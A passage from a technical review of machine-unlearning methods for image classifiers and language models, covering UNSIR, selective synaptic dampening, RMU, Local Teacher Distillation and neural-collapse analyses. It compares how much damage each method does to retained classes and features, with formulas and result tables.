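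The "impair" step trains the model for one epoch (one pass through the data) on the noise, labelled as the removed class, together with a sample of correctly labelled retained images. The model's error on the noise is large, so the gradients are also large. Learning to connect the class label with a meaningless pattern overwrites some of the weights that had connected the label with real images. The "repair" step then trains the model for another epoch on the retained images alone.

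The loss in the impair step has a floor of zero, but the authors use a high learning rate, so in practice the learning rate and the single epoch limit the damage. They tested different settings on a ResNet-18 that started with 77.86% retained accuracy and 81.01% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 class to be removed. Their standard learning rates were 0.02 for impair and 0.01 for repair, with 1,000 images per retained class. Each row below changes one setting, except the one for 1,000 images, and the figures are accuracies in percent:

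| Setting | Retained, after impair | Retained, after repair | Removed, after impair | Removed, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impair rate 0.001 | 77.75 | 69.45 | 72.06 | 0.80 |
| Impair rate 0.01 | 68.28 | 71.47 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Impair rate 0.1 | 24.17 | 41.07 | 1.70 | 0 |
| Repair rate 0.001 | 69.08 | 75.97 | 4.80 | 2.3 |
| 50 images per retained class | 13.95 | 34.81 | 43.43 | 0.89 |
| 1,000 images per retained class | 66.22 | 67.05 | 0.69 | 0 |
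| 3,000 images per retained class | 72.25 | 74.03 | 0.09 | 0 |

The retained images protect the model mainly during the impair step. With only 50 of these images per class, accuracy on the retained classes fell to 14%, and the repair step raised it only to 35%. A model that has lost this much accuracy needs more than one epoch on a few images to recover.

The first row shows that noise isn't always responsible for the unlearning. At an impair rate of 0.001, the noise had little effect on accuracy for either the removed class or the retained classes. The repair epoch, which used only retained data and no noise, then reduced accuracy on the removed class from 72% to under 1% and lowered accuracy on the retained classes by eight points. A lower repair rate restored most of the retained classes' accuracy but left a little accuracy on the removed class.

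Small differences in the table mean little, because four runs with identical impair settings finished that step with accuracies between 64.6% and 72.1% on the retained classes. In the main experiment, the model ended with 71.06% accuracy on the retained classes and 0% on the removed one, compared with 78.32% and 0% for the retrained reference. Gradient ascent reached 66.67% and 7.44%. These 2021 results come from a weak network. By comparison, the ResNet-18 that Gao and colleagues used started at about 94% accuracy.

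Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023), in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, later found that UNSIR left too much of the target class intact. When they used it to remove the class "rocket" from CIFAR-100 models, accuracy on the retained classes fell by less than three percentage points, but a ResNet-18 still recognised 29% of the rockets and a vision transformer 65%.

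### Scaling down weights

Their own method, selective synaptic dampening (SSD), changes the weights directly, without any training. It starts by measuring how important each weight θᵢ is for a dataset D, using the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix:

Fᵢ(D) = average over D of (∂ log p(y | x) / ∂θᵢ)²

Here p(y | x) is the probability that the model assigns to label y for image x. A weight has high importance if small changes to it strongly affect these probabilities.

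*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* had already used Fisher information to decide how much noise to add to each weight. In Foster and colleagues' test of that method on CIFAR-100, retained accuracy fell to 1.18%, about what guessing would achieve. They argue that setting every weight with any importance for the removed class to zero would be similarly catastrophic, because most weights have some. SSD therefore changes a weight only if it is much more important for the removed data than for the training data as a whole:

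if Fᵢ(removed) > α Fᵢ(all), then θᵢ ← β θᵢ, where β = min(λ Fᵢ(all) / Fᵢ(removed), 1)

The threshold α determines which weights shrink, and λ determines how much. For ResNet-18 on the CIFAR datasets, Foster and colleagues used α = 10 and λ = 1. With these settings, a weight that is 12 times as important for the removed class as for all the data shrinks to a twelfth of its value, while one that is nine times as important doesn't change. Every selected weight keeps at most a tenth of its value, so this dampening is close to deletion.

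The damage is limited because the rule runs once and can only move weights towards zero. Unlearning the rocket class in CIFAR-100 changed 1.7% of the weights. Accuracy on rockets fell from 80.90% to zero, while accuracy on the retained classes fell from 76.27% to 74.54%.

SSD can harm the retained classes because Fᵢ(all) averages a weight's importance over all the training data. Each CIFAR-100 class makes up 1% of that data, so if a weight is equally important for m classes, including the removed one, and irrelevant to the others, its importance for the removed class is 100/m times the average. With α = 10, SSD therefore shrinks any such weight that fewer than ten classes share. A weight shared only by the removed class and one similar class has a ratio of 50, so it loses 98% of its value even though it is just as important for the similar class.

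Foster and colleagues raised α to 50 for face recognition because faces resemble one another more than the CIFAR classes do. With a hundred equal classes, that threshold would leave unchanged any weight that two classes share equally. The choice of α also depends on the class's share of the data. On CIFAR-10, one class is a tenth of the data, so the ratio cannot exceed 10, and setting α to 10 would change nothing.

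Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024), in *Parameter-Tuning-Free Data Entry Error Unlearning with Adaptive Selective Synaptic Dampening*, found that α matters far more than λ. For the CIFAR-100 rockets, values between about 10 and 80 worked well. Lower values reduced accuracy on the retained classes, and higher values left the rocket images vulnerable to a membership attack. When the same images were part of a broader vehicle class, the range narrowed to between 5 and 25. They note that removing "baby" with the α that suited other classes caused a severe drop in performance. CIFAR-100 also contains boys, girls, men and women, so shared weights are a plausible cause.

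Schoepf and colleagues therefore set α automatically, so that the share of weights changed grows with the logarithm of the share of data to be removed. This avoids a search for α, but it doesn't adjust for how many other classes closely resemble the one being removed.

Habbati and colleagues give another reason to doubt that importance scores can isolate a class. They selected the half of the weights with the highest Fisher importance for the removed class, and this set was nearly the same as the one selected by SalUn's gradient rule, which is barely class-specific. The Jaccard overlap between the two sets was 0.83 on CIFAR-10 and 0.94 on CIFAR-100. The finding doesn't apply directly to SSD, which divides by the importance for all data and so should cancel much of what the classes have in common.

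### Misdirecting the activations of a language model

A language model that writes text has no fixed list of classes, so unlearning targets a body of knowledge instead. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduces Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), a method for removing knowledge that could help someone build biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. RMU changes the model's activations, the numbers that each layer computes for each token (a word or part of a word).

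Let h(t) be the activations for token t at a chosen layer, and h₀(t) the activations in a frozen copy of the original model. The loss has two terms:

L(removed) = average over removed text of ‖h(t) − c·u‖²

L(retained) = average over retained text of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²

Training minimises L(removed) + γ L(retained), where γ weights the second term. The vector u has length 1 and a random direction that stays fixed throughout training, and c sets the target distance for the activations along u. Li and colleagues draw the entries of u from between 0 and 1, which limits how much its direction can vary. In a large layer, two separate draws would have a cosine similarity of about 0.75. They update only the chosen layer and the two before it.

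The first term reaches its minimum of zero when every token of the removed text has the activations c·u, so training has a finite target. Li and colleagues' experiments suggest that the method works because later layers have difficulty processing the larger activations. A single value of c doesn't suit every layer, so *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) scales c to the size of the activations on the removed text, which makes the method effective at most layers.

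Like the retained term in NegGrad+, the second term protects only what its data cover. Li and colleagues collected harmless biology and computing texts for this purpose but got better results with Wikitext, a collection of general Wikipedia articles. Texts close to the removed subject tended to teach the model what it was supposed to lose. Harmless virology therefore had little protection, and the model lost much of it along with the hazardous material. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) also left closely related text out of both terms when they tested RMU in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, so nothing in the loss protected it.

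### What each method uses to protect the retained classes

In random-label unlearning, bad-teacher distillation, UNSIR and RMU, the component that degrades the model contains no information about which features the retained classes need. For example, a random label for a dog photograph is as likely to be "truck" as "cat", regardless of how many features dogs and cats share. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticizes methods like RMU for this, calling their perturbations "feature-agnostic" even where removed and retained knowledge overlap.

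These four methods protect the retained classes by also training on retained examples, but they use different training targets. Random-label unlearning and UNSIR use only the correct labels. The bad-teacher method uses the original model's full output probabilities. RMU uses the original model's activations at one layer, which constrains the features directly.

SSD uses the retained data to select which weights to suppress. But it computes only one importance score per weight for the whole dataset, so a weight that is vital to one small class can score low. It also does not check or repair the retained classes afterwards.

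## How an update on one class changes the others

Updating a model on one photograph changes its scores for others because it uses the same weights to score them all. For a linear model on fixed features, *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (Dolgova and Stich, 2026) derives the size of each change under gradient ascent and random labels, then checks whether real networks behave the same way.

### Ascent on a single point

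Linear regression predicts a number y from the features x by computing x·θ. The error on a point is r = x·θ − y, and the loss is r². Call the point to remove f and some retained point q. One ascent step with learning rate η changes the weights to

θ ← θ + 2η r(f) x_f

Taking the dot product with each point's features gives the new errors:

r(f) ← (1 + 2η|x_f|²) r(f)

r(q) ← r(q) + 2η (x_q·x_f) r(f)

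The error on f grows by the same factor at every step, and each step passes some of it on to q. If e_f is the original model's error on f, then after T steps

change in r(q) = (x_q·x_f / x_f·x_f) × ((1 + 2η|x_f|²)^T − 1) × e_f

Suppose all feature vectors have length 1, with η = 0.1, T = 10 and e_f = 0.1. The error on f grows by a factor of 1.2 per step and ends at 0.62, an increase of 0.52. The error on a retained point with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to f shifts by 0.42, and the error on one with a similarity of 0.1 shifts by 0.05. If both points started with no error, their losses would be 0.17 and 0.0027, a 64-fold difference.

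The last two factors in the formula are the change in f's own error. The change for q is therefore always a fixed share of it, (x_q·x_f) / (x_f·x_f), whatever the learning rate and number of steps. In this model, stopping earlier doesn't make ascent more selective, because it shrinks the intended effect and the side effect by the same factor. For the dog photograph in the three-feature example, the cat photograph's share is 0.98/1.46, or 67%. A truck photograph with the features (0.1, 0.1, 0.9) would have a share of 18%.

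A shift can also reduce an error, if q's error had the opposite sign to begin with. Dolgova and Stich therefore average over random noise in the labels, with variance σ². The expected squared error on q then exceeds the retrained model's by

(x_q·x_f)² × c × σ²

plus a remainder that shrinks as the number of training examples n grows. The constant c depends on the learning rate, the number of steps and f, but not on q. Retraining without f changes the expected loss on q by only about 1/n², so almost the whole gap comes from the ascent.

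If q is at right angles to f, q's share is zero. This agrees with Melamed and colleagues' proof that one ascent step of the right size can succeed when the examples are nearly at right angles.

### Adding the retained data to the objective

Plain ascent spreads through the raw dot product. Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026), in *Loss is Not Behavior*, show that a different kind of overlap matters once the objective also includes the retained data, as in NegGrad+. For linear regression with one removed point, the gap between the unlearned and the retrained model's prediction for q is

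(ρ/n) k(q, f) e / (1 − (ρ/n) k(f, f)), where k(a, b) = x_aᵀ H⁻¹ x_b

Here ρ is the weight on the ascent term and e is the retrained model's error on f. The matrix H measures how strongly the retained examples use each direction in feature space, plus a small constant from the penalty on large weights. The formula uses the inverse of H, so overlap counts for less in directions that the retained examples use heavily.

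Suppose H has the value 1 for a common feature and 0.1 for a rare one. If q and f have both features to the same degree, the rare feature contributes ten times as much to k(q, f) as the common one. Training on the retained data therefore protects a feature that many classes share, such as fur, much better than one that the removed class shares with a single small class.

Ascent becomes unstable as (ρ/n) k(f, f) approaches 1, because the denominator approaches zero and the gap grows without limit. In the linear case, the gap can be calculated from the original model before unlearning. For neural networks, Zhao and colleagues rely on an approximation that holds only near the retrained model.

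Overlap can even push a weight in the wrong direction. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues analyse a logistic regression in which the size of each weight depends on how common its feature is. Suppose 10% of the retained examples have a certain feature, 5% of the removed ones do, and the removed examples make up a tenth of the data. The feature's frequency is then 9.5% in the full data and 10% in the retained data, so retraining slightly raises its weight. Equal parts of descent on the retained examples and ascent on the removed ones produce the weight that would suit a frequency of 10% − 5% = 5%. The weight therefore falls a lot instead of rising slightly, and stopping early doesn't help because even the first step lowers it.

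### Random labels, with and without fine-tuning

Dolgova and Stich's second model is a logistic regression with two labels and at least as many features as training examples. A point's score is s = x·θ, and a score of 0 makes both labels equally likely. The original and retrained models give the same scores to every retained training point. Unlearning then trains only on the removed points, F, and tosses a coin for each label at every step. For a retained point q, the gap after T steps is

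s_T(q) − s_retrained(q) = (Γ − 1) s₀(q) + α·(s_T(F) − Γ s₀(F))

where s₀ is the score before unlearning. Γ measures how much weight decay, the gradual shrinking of all weights during training, has shrunk them, and equals 1 if there is none. With one removed point, α is the same share as before, x_q·x_f / x_f·x_f. With several, α lists the coefficients that best rebuild q's features out of those of the removed points.

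For example, with one removed point and no weight decay, unlearning might lower that point's score from 3 to 0. A retained point that also had a score of 3 would then fall to 0.6 if its share is 0.8, and the probability of its correct label would drop from 0.95 to 0.65. If its share is 0.1, its score would fall only to 2.7 and the probability to 0.94. Points with more overlap also vary more from run to run, because the randomness of the labels affects them through the same α.

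The damage stays local only if the unlearning run is short. If the run continues with weight decay, every score eventually falls to zero, even for points that share no features with the removed ones, and the model's predictions become no better than chance for all classes.

The usual repair is to train on the retained data as well. If this training uses all the retained examples and runs to convergence with vanishing weight decay, the model's average scores on the retained training points return to those of the retrained model. New inputs are another matter. Split the features of a new input q into a part built from retained examples and a part q_F built from removed ones. The final score is then

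s(q) = s_retrained(q) − s_retrained(q_F)

For example, let q be the average of a retained point that the retrained model scores at 4 and a removed point that it scores at 2. The retrained model gives q a score of 3. The unlearned model gives the removed point a score of 0, so it gives q a score of only 2.

So a model can match the retrained one on every retained training image and still be wrong about new images that resemble the removed data. Accuracy on the retained training images would not reveal this. The gap exists because random labels pull the removed point's score to 0, while the retrained model would give it 2. The formula suggests that a better target for the removed points would close the gap.

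### Half of the couches

Dolgova and Stich call the predicted pattern "localized collateral forgetting", in which damage, measured against the retrained model, is concentrated near the removed data. They first looked for it on MNIST, where they removed the whole class of 9s with either 120 steps of ascent or 300 steps of random-label training, using no retained data. With both methods, the digits whose features were closest to those of the 9s tended to fall furthest below the retrained model's accuracy, though there were only nine retained digits to compare.

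Their main experiment is a partial deletion. They removed half of the images of one CIFAR-100 class, "couch", from a ResNet-56. The figures are averages over five runs, in percent, and all but the last column are for training images:

| Method | All retained images | Remaining couches | Removed couches | Couches in the test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 99.9 | 99.7 | 47.4 | 49.6 |
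| Gradient ascent | 98.6 | 66.6 | 68.6 | 31.0 |
| Random labels | 94.6 | 88.2 | 73.2 | 50.2 |
| SalUn | 94.3 | 81.2 | 67.2 | 43.0 |
| Training on retained data only | 94.1 | 95.2 | 79.0 | 58.6 |
| Local Teacher Distillation | 99.4 | 97.4 | 53.4 | 43.0 |

Gradient ascent lowered accuracy on the retained images by 1.3 points overall, but by 33.1 points on the remaining couches. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so 250 couches remained among the 49,750 retained images. The model made about 650 more mistakes, about 83 of them on couches. Couches were therefore 0.5% of the retained images but about an eighth of the extra mistakes. Even getting every remaining couch wrong would have lowered average accuracy by only half a point.

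Ascent also failed to separate the two halves of the class. Afterward, the model's accuracy was nearly the same on the couches it was supposed to forget (68.6%) as on those it was supposed to keep (66.6%), compared with 47.4% and 99.7% for the retrained model. This is expected from the linear formula, since the two groups have nearly the same features.

Training on retained data only serves as a control. It lost 5.8 points overall and 4.5 on the couches, so its damage wasn't concentrated on them. Random labels lost 5.3 points overall but 11.4 on the couches. The extra loss on couches therefore seems to come from the degrading updates, while the general loss probably comes from twenty more epochs of training.

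Dolgova and Stich found a similar effect when they repeated the couch experiment with apples, hamsters, oak trees, roads and sharks. Ascent caused drops of between 27.8 and 43.2 points on the remaining images of the class and between 1.9 and 4.4 points overall. When they removed 90% of the couches, the drop on the remaining tenth was 66.4 points.

These experiments don't show how much removing all the couches would harm chairs or beds. In a partial deletion, the nearest retained images have the same label as the removed ones, which makes them especially vulnerable. Dolgova and Stich also grouped all retained images, whatever their class, by similarity to the removed couches. The most similar groups had the largest gaps to the retrained model, and the same was true of the test images. At most 250 of the thousand nearest retained images can be couches, so this pattern probably extends to other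 classes, but the figures above don't measure the effect on those classes separately.

A similar pattern appears in language models. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) compares a model's answers before and after unlearning, using ROUGE-L, a measure of shared wording. The answers changed most for retained examples whose internal representations were closest to those of the removed text. The paper's remedy is to sample those examples more often during training.

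### Better targets from a local teacher

Dolgova and Stich's own remedy, Local Teacher Distillation, changes what the model learns about the removed images. The ideal target would be the retrained model's output for each one, but getting it would require retraining. The method estimates it with a small network trained on the part of the data that matters most:

1. Average the features of the removed images, and find the 1,000 retained images whose features are most similar to that average.
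2. Train a small network, a ResNet-8, on those 1,000 images with their correct labels.
3. Run this "teacher" on the removed images. Keep its three highest probabilities for each image and rescale them to sum to 1.
4. Train the original model on all the retained images with their correct labels and on the removed images with the teacher's probabilities.

For the couches, this took 227 seconds, compared with 1,559 for retraining and 2 for gradient ascent. The model lost 0.5 points of retained accuracy overall and 2.2 on the remaining couches. Its accuracy on the removed couches was 53.4%, closer than any other method's to the retrained model's 47.4%. Averaged over four measures (accuracy on removed, retained and test images, and a membership attack), it differed from the retrained model by 2.4 points. The next best method differed by 6.6 points, and gradient ascent by 7.7.

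It did less well on new couches, scoring 6.6 points below the retrained model. With 90% of the couches removed, it lost 23.2 points on the remaining ones, far less than ascent lost but still a large drop.

The choice of images for the teacher turned out to matter for some of these results and not for others:

| Images used to train the teacher | Remaining couches | Removed couches | Couches in the test set |
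|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 nearest | 97.4 | 53.4 | 43.0 |
| Random | 97.6 | 20.0 | 37.6 |
| Farthest | 96.2 | 15.9 | 37.8 |
| Retrained reference | 99.7 | 47.4 | 49.6 |

A teacher trained on random images almost never predicts "couch", so it poorly approximates the retrained model. Its poor targets hurt results on the removed couches and, less clearly, on new ones, but not on the remaining training couches. This fits the fine-tuning result that training on the retained data restores performance on the retained training points whatever the targets are, while performance on new inputs nearby still depends on the targets. The support is weak, because the difference on the test couches is only about five points, with standard deviations of four to six.

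Two other variants show why the method needs a separate network. When the teacher used the original model's features, it recognised 98.5% of the removed couch images because those features had been trained on them, and the final model forgot almost nothing. When there was no teacher and the targets came directly from the labels of neighbouring images, accuracy on the removed couch images was still 67.1% or higher.

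When a whole class is removed, none of the teacher's training images carry its label, so the teacher never predicts that class. The targets then reflect which other classes an image resembles. This is sensible, but the advantage over older methods may be smaller here. In a later test that removed twenty whole CIFAR-100 classes, *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* reports overall test accuracy of 65.9% for Local Teacher Distillation and 67.4% for NegGrad+, compared with 70.8% for the retrained reference.

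### When the features move

Every derivation so far assumes fixed features. In a real network, unlearning also changes the feature extractor, so the overlap between two images can grow or shrink during the run. Retraining may produce features that the original model never had, which no calculation based on the original features would reveal.

In *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?*, Dolgova, Stich and Amartya Sanyal construct a small model in which this happens. Each input has a label of +1 or −1 and two sources of information about it. The first is a shortcut s, which always has the same sign as the label. The second is a pair of numbers z, whose product has the same sign as the label in the retained data and the opposite sign in the removed data. The removed data make up a fraction ε of the whole, which can be arbitrarily small, but their z values are larger, so the two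 groups' effects on the product feature cancel exactly in the full data.

The network is

f(x) = a·s + ½(u·z)² − ½(v·z)²

Training adjusts the number a and the vectors u and v. The difference of squares lets the network represent the product, but only if u and v move apart. The paper measures each feature's strength by how much its response varies across the data, then follows the ratio of shortcut strength to product strength:

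| Training | Shortcut strength divided by product strength |
|---|---|
| Original model | Infinite, as the product feature never develops |
| Retrained reference | Falls towards 0 |
| Random labels, with or without retained data | Approaches (1 − ε)/2ε |
| Gradient ascent | Reaches the retrained model's ratio, but can need almost as long as retraining |

The retrained model relies mostly on the product feature, even though the shortcut still works perfectly. Once the removed data no longer cancel the product feature, it grows at a rate proportional to its own size and overtakes the shortcut. Unlearning in this case requires the model to learn a new feature, which methods that only suppress weights cannot make it do.

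Random labels lead to a different result because they train the model to give the removed inputs a score of zero. In those inputs, the shortcut and the product point to opposite labels, so the model can reach zero by balancing one against the other, which requires keeping the shortcut. With ε = 0.05, the shortcut ends up 9.5 times as strong as the product by this measure. Training on the retained data at the same time doesn't change that ratio.

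Gradient ascent does better here because, in this particular construction, the removed data contradict the product rule. Raising the loss on them therefore strengthens that rule, which holds for the retained data. Ascent reaches the right ratio partly by weakening the shortcut, whereas retraining strengthens both features. If the shortcut is strong or the product feature starts out very weak, the time ascent needs approaches the full retraining time. The removed group also contains both labels, so this is a model of deleting a subgroup rather than a class.

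Differences of this kind can stay hidden until someone trains the model further. Suppose an unlearned model and a retrained model give identical outputs, and someone then updates only the final layer of each on image i. The scores of image j change in proportion to h(i)·h(j), the same kind of overlap as in the regression. If this overlap differs between the two models, their outputs for image j differ after a single step.

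To test this in real networks, the paper removed one class from each of CIFAR-100's twenty families of related classes, a fifth of the training data. The network was a ViT-Tiny, a small transformer that had first been trained on a much larger image collection. Seven of the eight unlearning methods brought accuracy on the removed classes below 3%. The researchers then identified the main patterns of response that recurred across twenty retrained models and measured how much of them, weighted by strength, had no counterpart in the unlearned models. They also trained a linear probe on each network's features to identify flowers in Flowers-102, a separate dataset:

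| Model | Missing features | Accuracy on flowers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 0.000 | 90.29 |
| Original model | 0.049 | 89.71 |
| Local Teacher Distillation | 0.099 | 85.49 |
| SalUn | 0.134 | 80.40 |
| Training on retained data only | 0.139 | 79.62 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.144 | 84.44 |
| Random labels | 0.160 | 75.46 |

Models that lacked more of the retrained features generally did worse on flowers, although NegGrad+ did better than expected from its score. Random labels lowered performance on flowers by almost 15 points, even though this task is unrelated to the removed classes. Training on the retained data alone lowered it by more than 10 points, so much of this damage may again come from continued training rather than the attempt to forget.

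The researchers also intervened directly by taking the missing responses from a retrained model and adding them to the features of the SalUn model. This recovered most of the lost accuracy on flowers, and adding random responses didn't have the same effect. This is better evidence than the correlation, but the control is weak because other features of the retrained model might have helped too, and the experiment doesn't compare them with the missing ones.

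A second test used a linear probe trained on the retained data and half of the removed images. Among the models whose features had moved away from the original model's, those with features furthest from the retrained model's also differed most from it in accuracy on the removed classes. The Representation Unlearning method came closest to the retrained model on the standard accuracy measures, but its features for the removed images were the furthest from the retrained model's.

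The size of these changes depends on what is removed. Removing a single digit class from a ViT-Tiny trained on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, left the features of most unlearned models close to those of the original.

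## Whether the features or only the final layer are damaged

Deleting a class's weight vector from the final layer stops a model from predicting that class without changing any features. If other unlearning methods mostly do something similar, the explanation given so far, that unlearning changes features the retained classes need, can't account for much of the harm to those classes.

### What a new final layer recovers

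Gao and colleagues tested seven methods on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18, and on Tiny-ImageNet with the larger ResNet-50. They repeated each removal with five to ten different choices of classes. One of the methods was SCRUB, which trains a copy of the model to agree with the original on retained images and disagree with it on removed ones. The figures below are for one removed CIFAR-10 class, in percent of test images:

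| Method | Retained, output | Removed, output | Removed, probe | Removed, prototype | Retained, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94.0 | 94.0 | 94.0 | 94.0 | 94.0 |
| Retrained reference | 94.7 | 0.0 | 77.4 | 47.1 | 90.5 |
| Random labels | 92.9 | 0.0 | 92.5 | 80.3 | 92.7 |
| SalUn | 93.2 | 0.0 | 92.6 | 93.7 | 93.1 |
| UNSIR | 91.8 | 0.5 | 85.3 | 62.7 | 89.7 |
| SCRUB | 91.4 | 0.0 | 74.8 | 55.3 | 91.7 |
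| NegGrad+ | 92.9 | 0.0 | 67.1 | 52.0 | 92.1 |

After random-label unlearning, the model never predicts the removed class, but a linear probe on its features still identifies the class almost as often as the original model did. In one run that removed the airplane class, forget accuracy fell to zero within the first few iterations, while the probe and prototype accuracies stayed high throughout.

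NegGrad+ damaged the features more. The probe recognised the removed class 67.1% of the time, ten percentage points less often than with the retrained reference. Gao and colleagues call the general pattern an "illusion of unlearning", a description that fits random labels and SalUn better than it fits gradient ascent.

A fall in the last column may mean that the removed class has become harder to tell from the others, while the retained classes are still as easy to tell from one another. This is because the probe chooses among all ten classes, including the removed one, so it can mistake a cat for a dog. Even the retrained reference scores only 90.5% in this column, although its own final layer reaches 94.7% on the same images.

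### Neural collapse and one reversed weight vector

Gao and colleagues explain how a class can disappear from the output yet remain in the features by using neural collapse, a pattern that Papyan, Han and Donoho described in 2020. It appears when training continues after the training error has almost reached zero, and it has four parts:

- The features of each training image move close to the average for its class.
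- Measured from the overall average, the class averages have equal lengths and are as far apart as possible. With K classes, the cosine between any two is −1/(K − 1).
- Each class's weight vector points in the same direction as its class average.
- The model therefore predicts the class whose average is nearest.

The original model in the table fits this description, since its output, probe and prototype accuracies are all 94.0%.

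The paper then asks what NegGrad+ would do to the final layer of a fully collapsed network if the features could not move. With a penalty on large weights, which gives the objective a finite minimum, the solution has the form

w(removed) = −(1 − γ) μ(removed)

w(retained class i) ∝ α μᵢ + β μ(removed)

Here μ is a class average, and α, β and γ lie between 0 and 1. The removed class's weight vector points directly away from that class's average, and the other classes' weight vectors turn slightly towards that average.

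Suppose there are three classes, whose averages have length 1 and lie 120 degrees apart. With α = 0.8, β = 0.2 and γ = 0.5, removing "dog" changes the scores as follows:

| Photograph | Cat score | Dog score | Truck score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, before | −0.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Dog, after | −0.2 | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| Cat, before | 1.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Cat, after | 0.7 | 0.25 | −0.5 |

The model no longer classifies the dog as a dog, and it still classifies the cat correctly. But the cat's lead over the next class has shrunk from 1.5 to 0.45, and the next class is now "dog", because a vector that points away from dogs points partly towards the other classes. A change to the final layer alone can therefore bring the retained classes closer to being misclassified. The effect is weaker with more classes. With ten classes and the same three constants, the lead falls from 1.11 to 0.72.

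The result proves that changing the final layer is enough to unlearn a class, but not that real methods leave the features unchanged. Gao and colleagues measured the angle between each class's final-layer weight vector and its average feature vector in unlearned CIFAR-10 models. The two vectors were still aligned for the retained classes but not for the removed one. Either vector could have moved, so the measurement doesn't show whether the features or the final layer changed.

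Other measurements suggest that unlearning does change the features. Yong and colleagues compared unlearned CIFAR-10 models with retrained ones on the removed class. The original model had a CKA similarity of 0.58 to the retrained models. A model unlearned with random labels would have had the same score if its features had not changed, but it scored only 0.09. Random labels can therefore rearrange a class's features almost completely, even though the class remained easy to separate from the rest in Gao and colleagues' models.

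### Updating only the final layer

A more direct test is to run each method twice, once on the whole model and once on the final layer alone. In the second case, the features can't change, so any harm to the retained classes must come from the final layer. Gao and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. These are the retained accuracies on CIFAR-100, in percent:

| Method | One class removed, all layers | One class removed, final layer | Ten classes removed, all layers | Ten classes removed, final layer |
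|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 74.6 | – | 74.5 | – |
| NegGrad+ | 69.9 | 73.3 | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| Random labels | 72.3 | 73.9 | 72.2 | 74.1 |
| SalUn | 73.0 | 73.9 | 72.9 | 74.0 |
| SCRUB | 73.7 | 74.0 | 74.6 | 74.0 |
| UNSIR | 73.8 | 74.6 | 73.6 | 74.3 |

The final layer alone was nearly always enough to stop the model from predicting the removed classes. The highest accuracy on removed classes in these final-layer runs was 5%, for SCRUB with one class removed.

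Random labels, SalUn and UNSIR lost between 0.7 and 1.9 points more when they changed all the layers than when they changed only the last. With one class removed, the difference was larger for NegGrad+, which lost 4.7 points when it changed all the layers and 1.3 when it changed only the last. This supports the idea that changes to the feature extractor cause much of the harm.

With ten classes removed, the NegGrad+ result reversed. The final-layer version lost 7.6 points of retained accuracy, about twice as much as the full version, even though it left the features unchanged. Its standard deviation across class choices was 6.25 points, compared with about one point for the full version, so a few bad runs probably pulled the average down. Even so, those runs show that a large loss of retained accuracy doesn't necessarily mean the features are damaged. The full version may have done better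 because it could also move the removed classes' features, so the final layer didn't have to change as much.

The probe can help locate the loss after full NegGrad+. The table gives the number of points lost on the retained classes compared with the original model. The last column gives the probe's loss after retraining, as a guide to how much confusion with the removed classes might contribute:

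| Collection | Classes removed | NegGrad+, output | NegGrad+, probe | Retrained, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 0.7 | 5.9 | 8.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1 | 4.7 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 | 3.7 | 2.2 | 5.0 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 1 | 7.3 | 4.7 | −0.8 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 20 | 6.1 | 4.2 | −0.2 |

The features are most clearly damaged on Tiny-ImageNet, where about two thirds of the accuracy loss remained after fitting a new final layer. Retraining slightly raised the probe's accuracy there, so confusion with the removed classes is unlikely to explain the remaining loss. With one CIFAR-100 class removed, a new final layer recovered more than half of the accuracy loss. On CIFAR-10, the probe's accuracy fell less after NegGrad+ than after retraining, so there is no clear sign that the features became worse at separating the retained classes.

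The training settings explain some of these differences. Gao and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0001 for NegGrad+ on CIFAR-10 and 0.005, fifty times as high, on CIFAR-100. A ResNet-18 might well be damaged more on CIFAR-10 at the higher rate.

### Forcing the change into the features

If a method takes the easy route through the final layer, one remedy is to close that route. Gao and colleagues do so with a class-mean classifier, which they combine with existing unlearning methods:

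1. Compute the average features of every class, including the removed one.
2. Subtract the overall average from each, rescale the results to length 1 and use them as the weight vectors of the final layer.
3. Freeze the final layer and train the feature extractor for one epoch with the chosen unlearning objective.
4. Recompute the averages and repeat.

The weight vector for "dog" now always points toward the average feature vector for dog photographs, so training can't turn it away. To lower the dog score, training has to change the extractor so that the features of dog photographs become less like one another or more like those of other classes.

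These are the results for one removed class, in percent. "Retained" is the model's own accuracy, and "probe" is the linear probe's accuracy on the removed class:

| Method | CIFAR-10 retained | CIFAR-10 probe | CIFAR-100 retained | CIFAR-100 probe | Tiny-ImageNet retained | Tiny-ImageNet probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94.0 | 94.0 | 74.6 | 75.0 | 65.3 | 60.8 |
| Retrained reference | 94.7 | 77.4 | 76.0 | 85.2 | 66.5 | 46.4 |
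| Random labels, class-mean | 94.3 | 85.7 | 74.4 | 59.2 | 62.0 | 32.8 |
| SalUn, class-mean | 94.3 | 84.7 | 74.6 | 59.4 | 62.6 | 41.2 |
| NegGrad+, class-mean | 91.9 | 68.0 | 71.8 | 55.2 | 61.2 | 41.2 |
| SCRUB, class-mean | 92.5 | 60.7 | 73.9 | 55.6 | 61.6 | 36.8 |
| UNSIR, class-mean | 91.8 | 31.2 | 72.7 | 35.2 | 60.8 | 26.8 |

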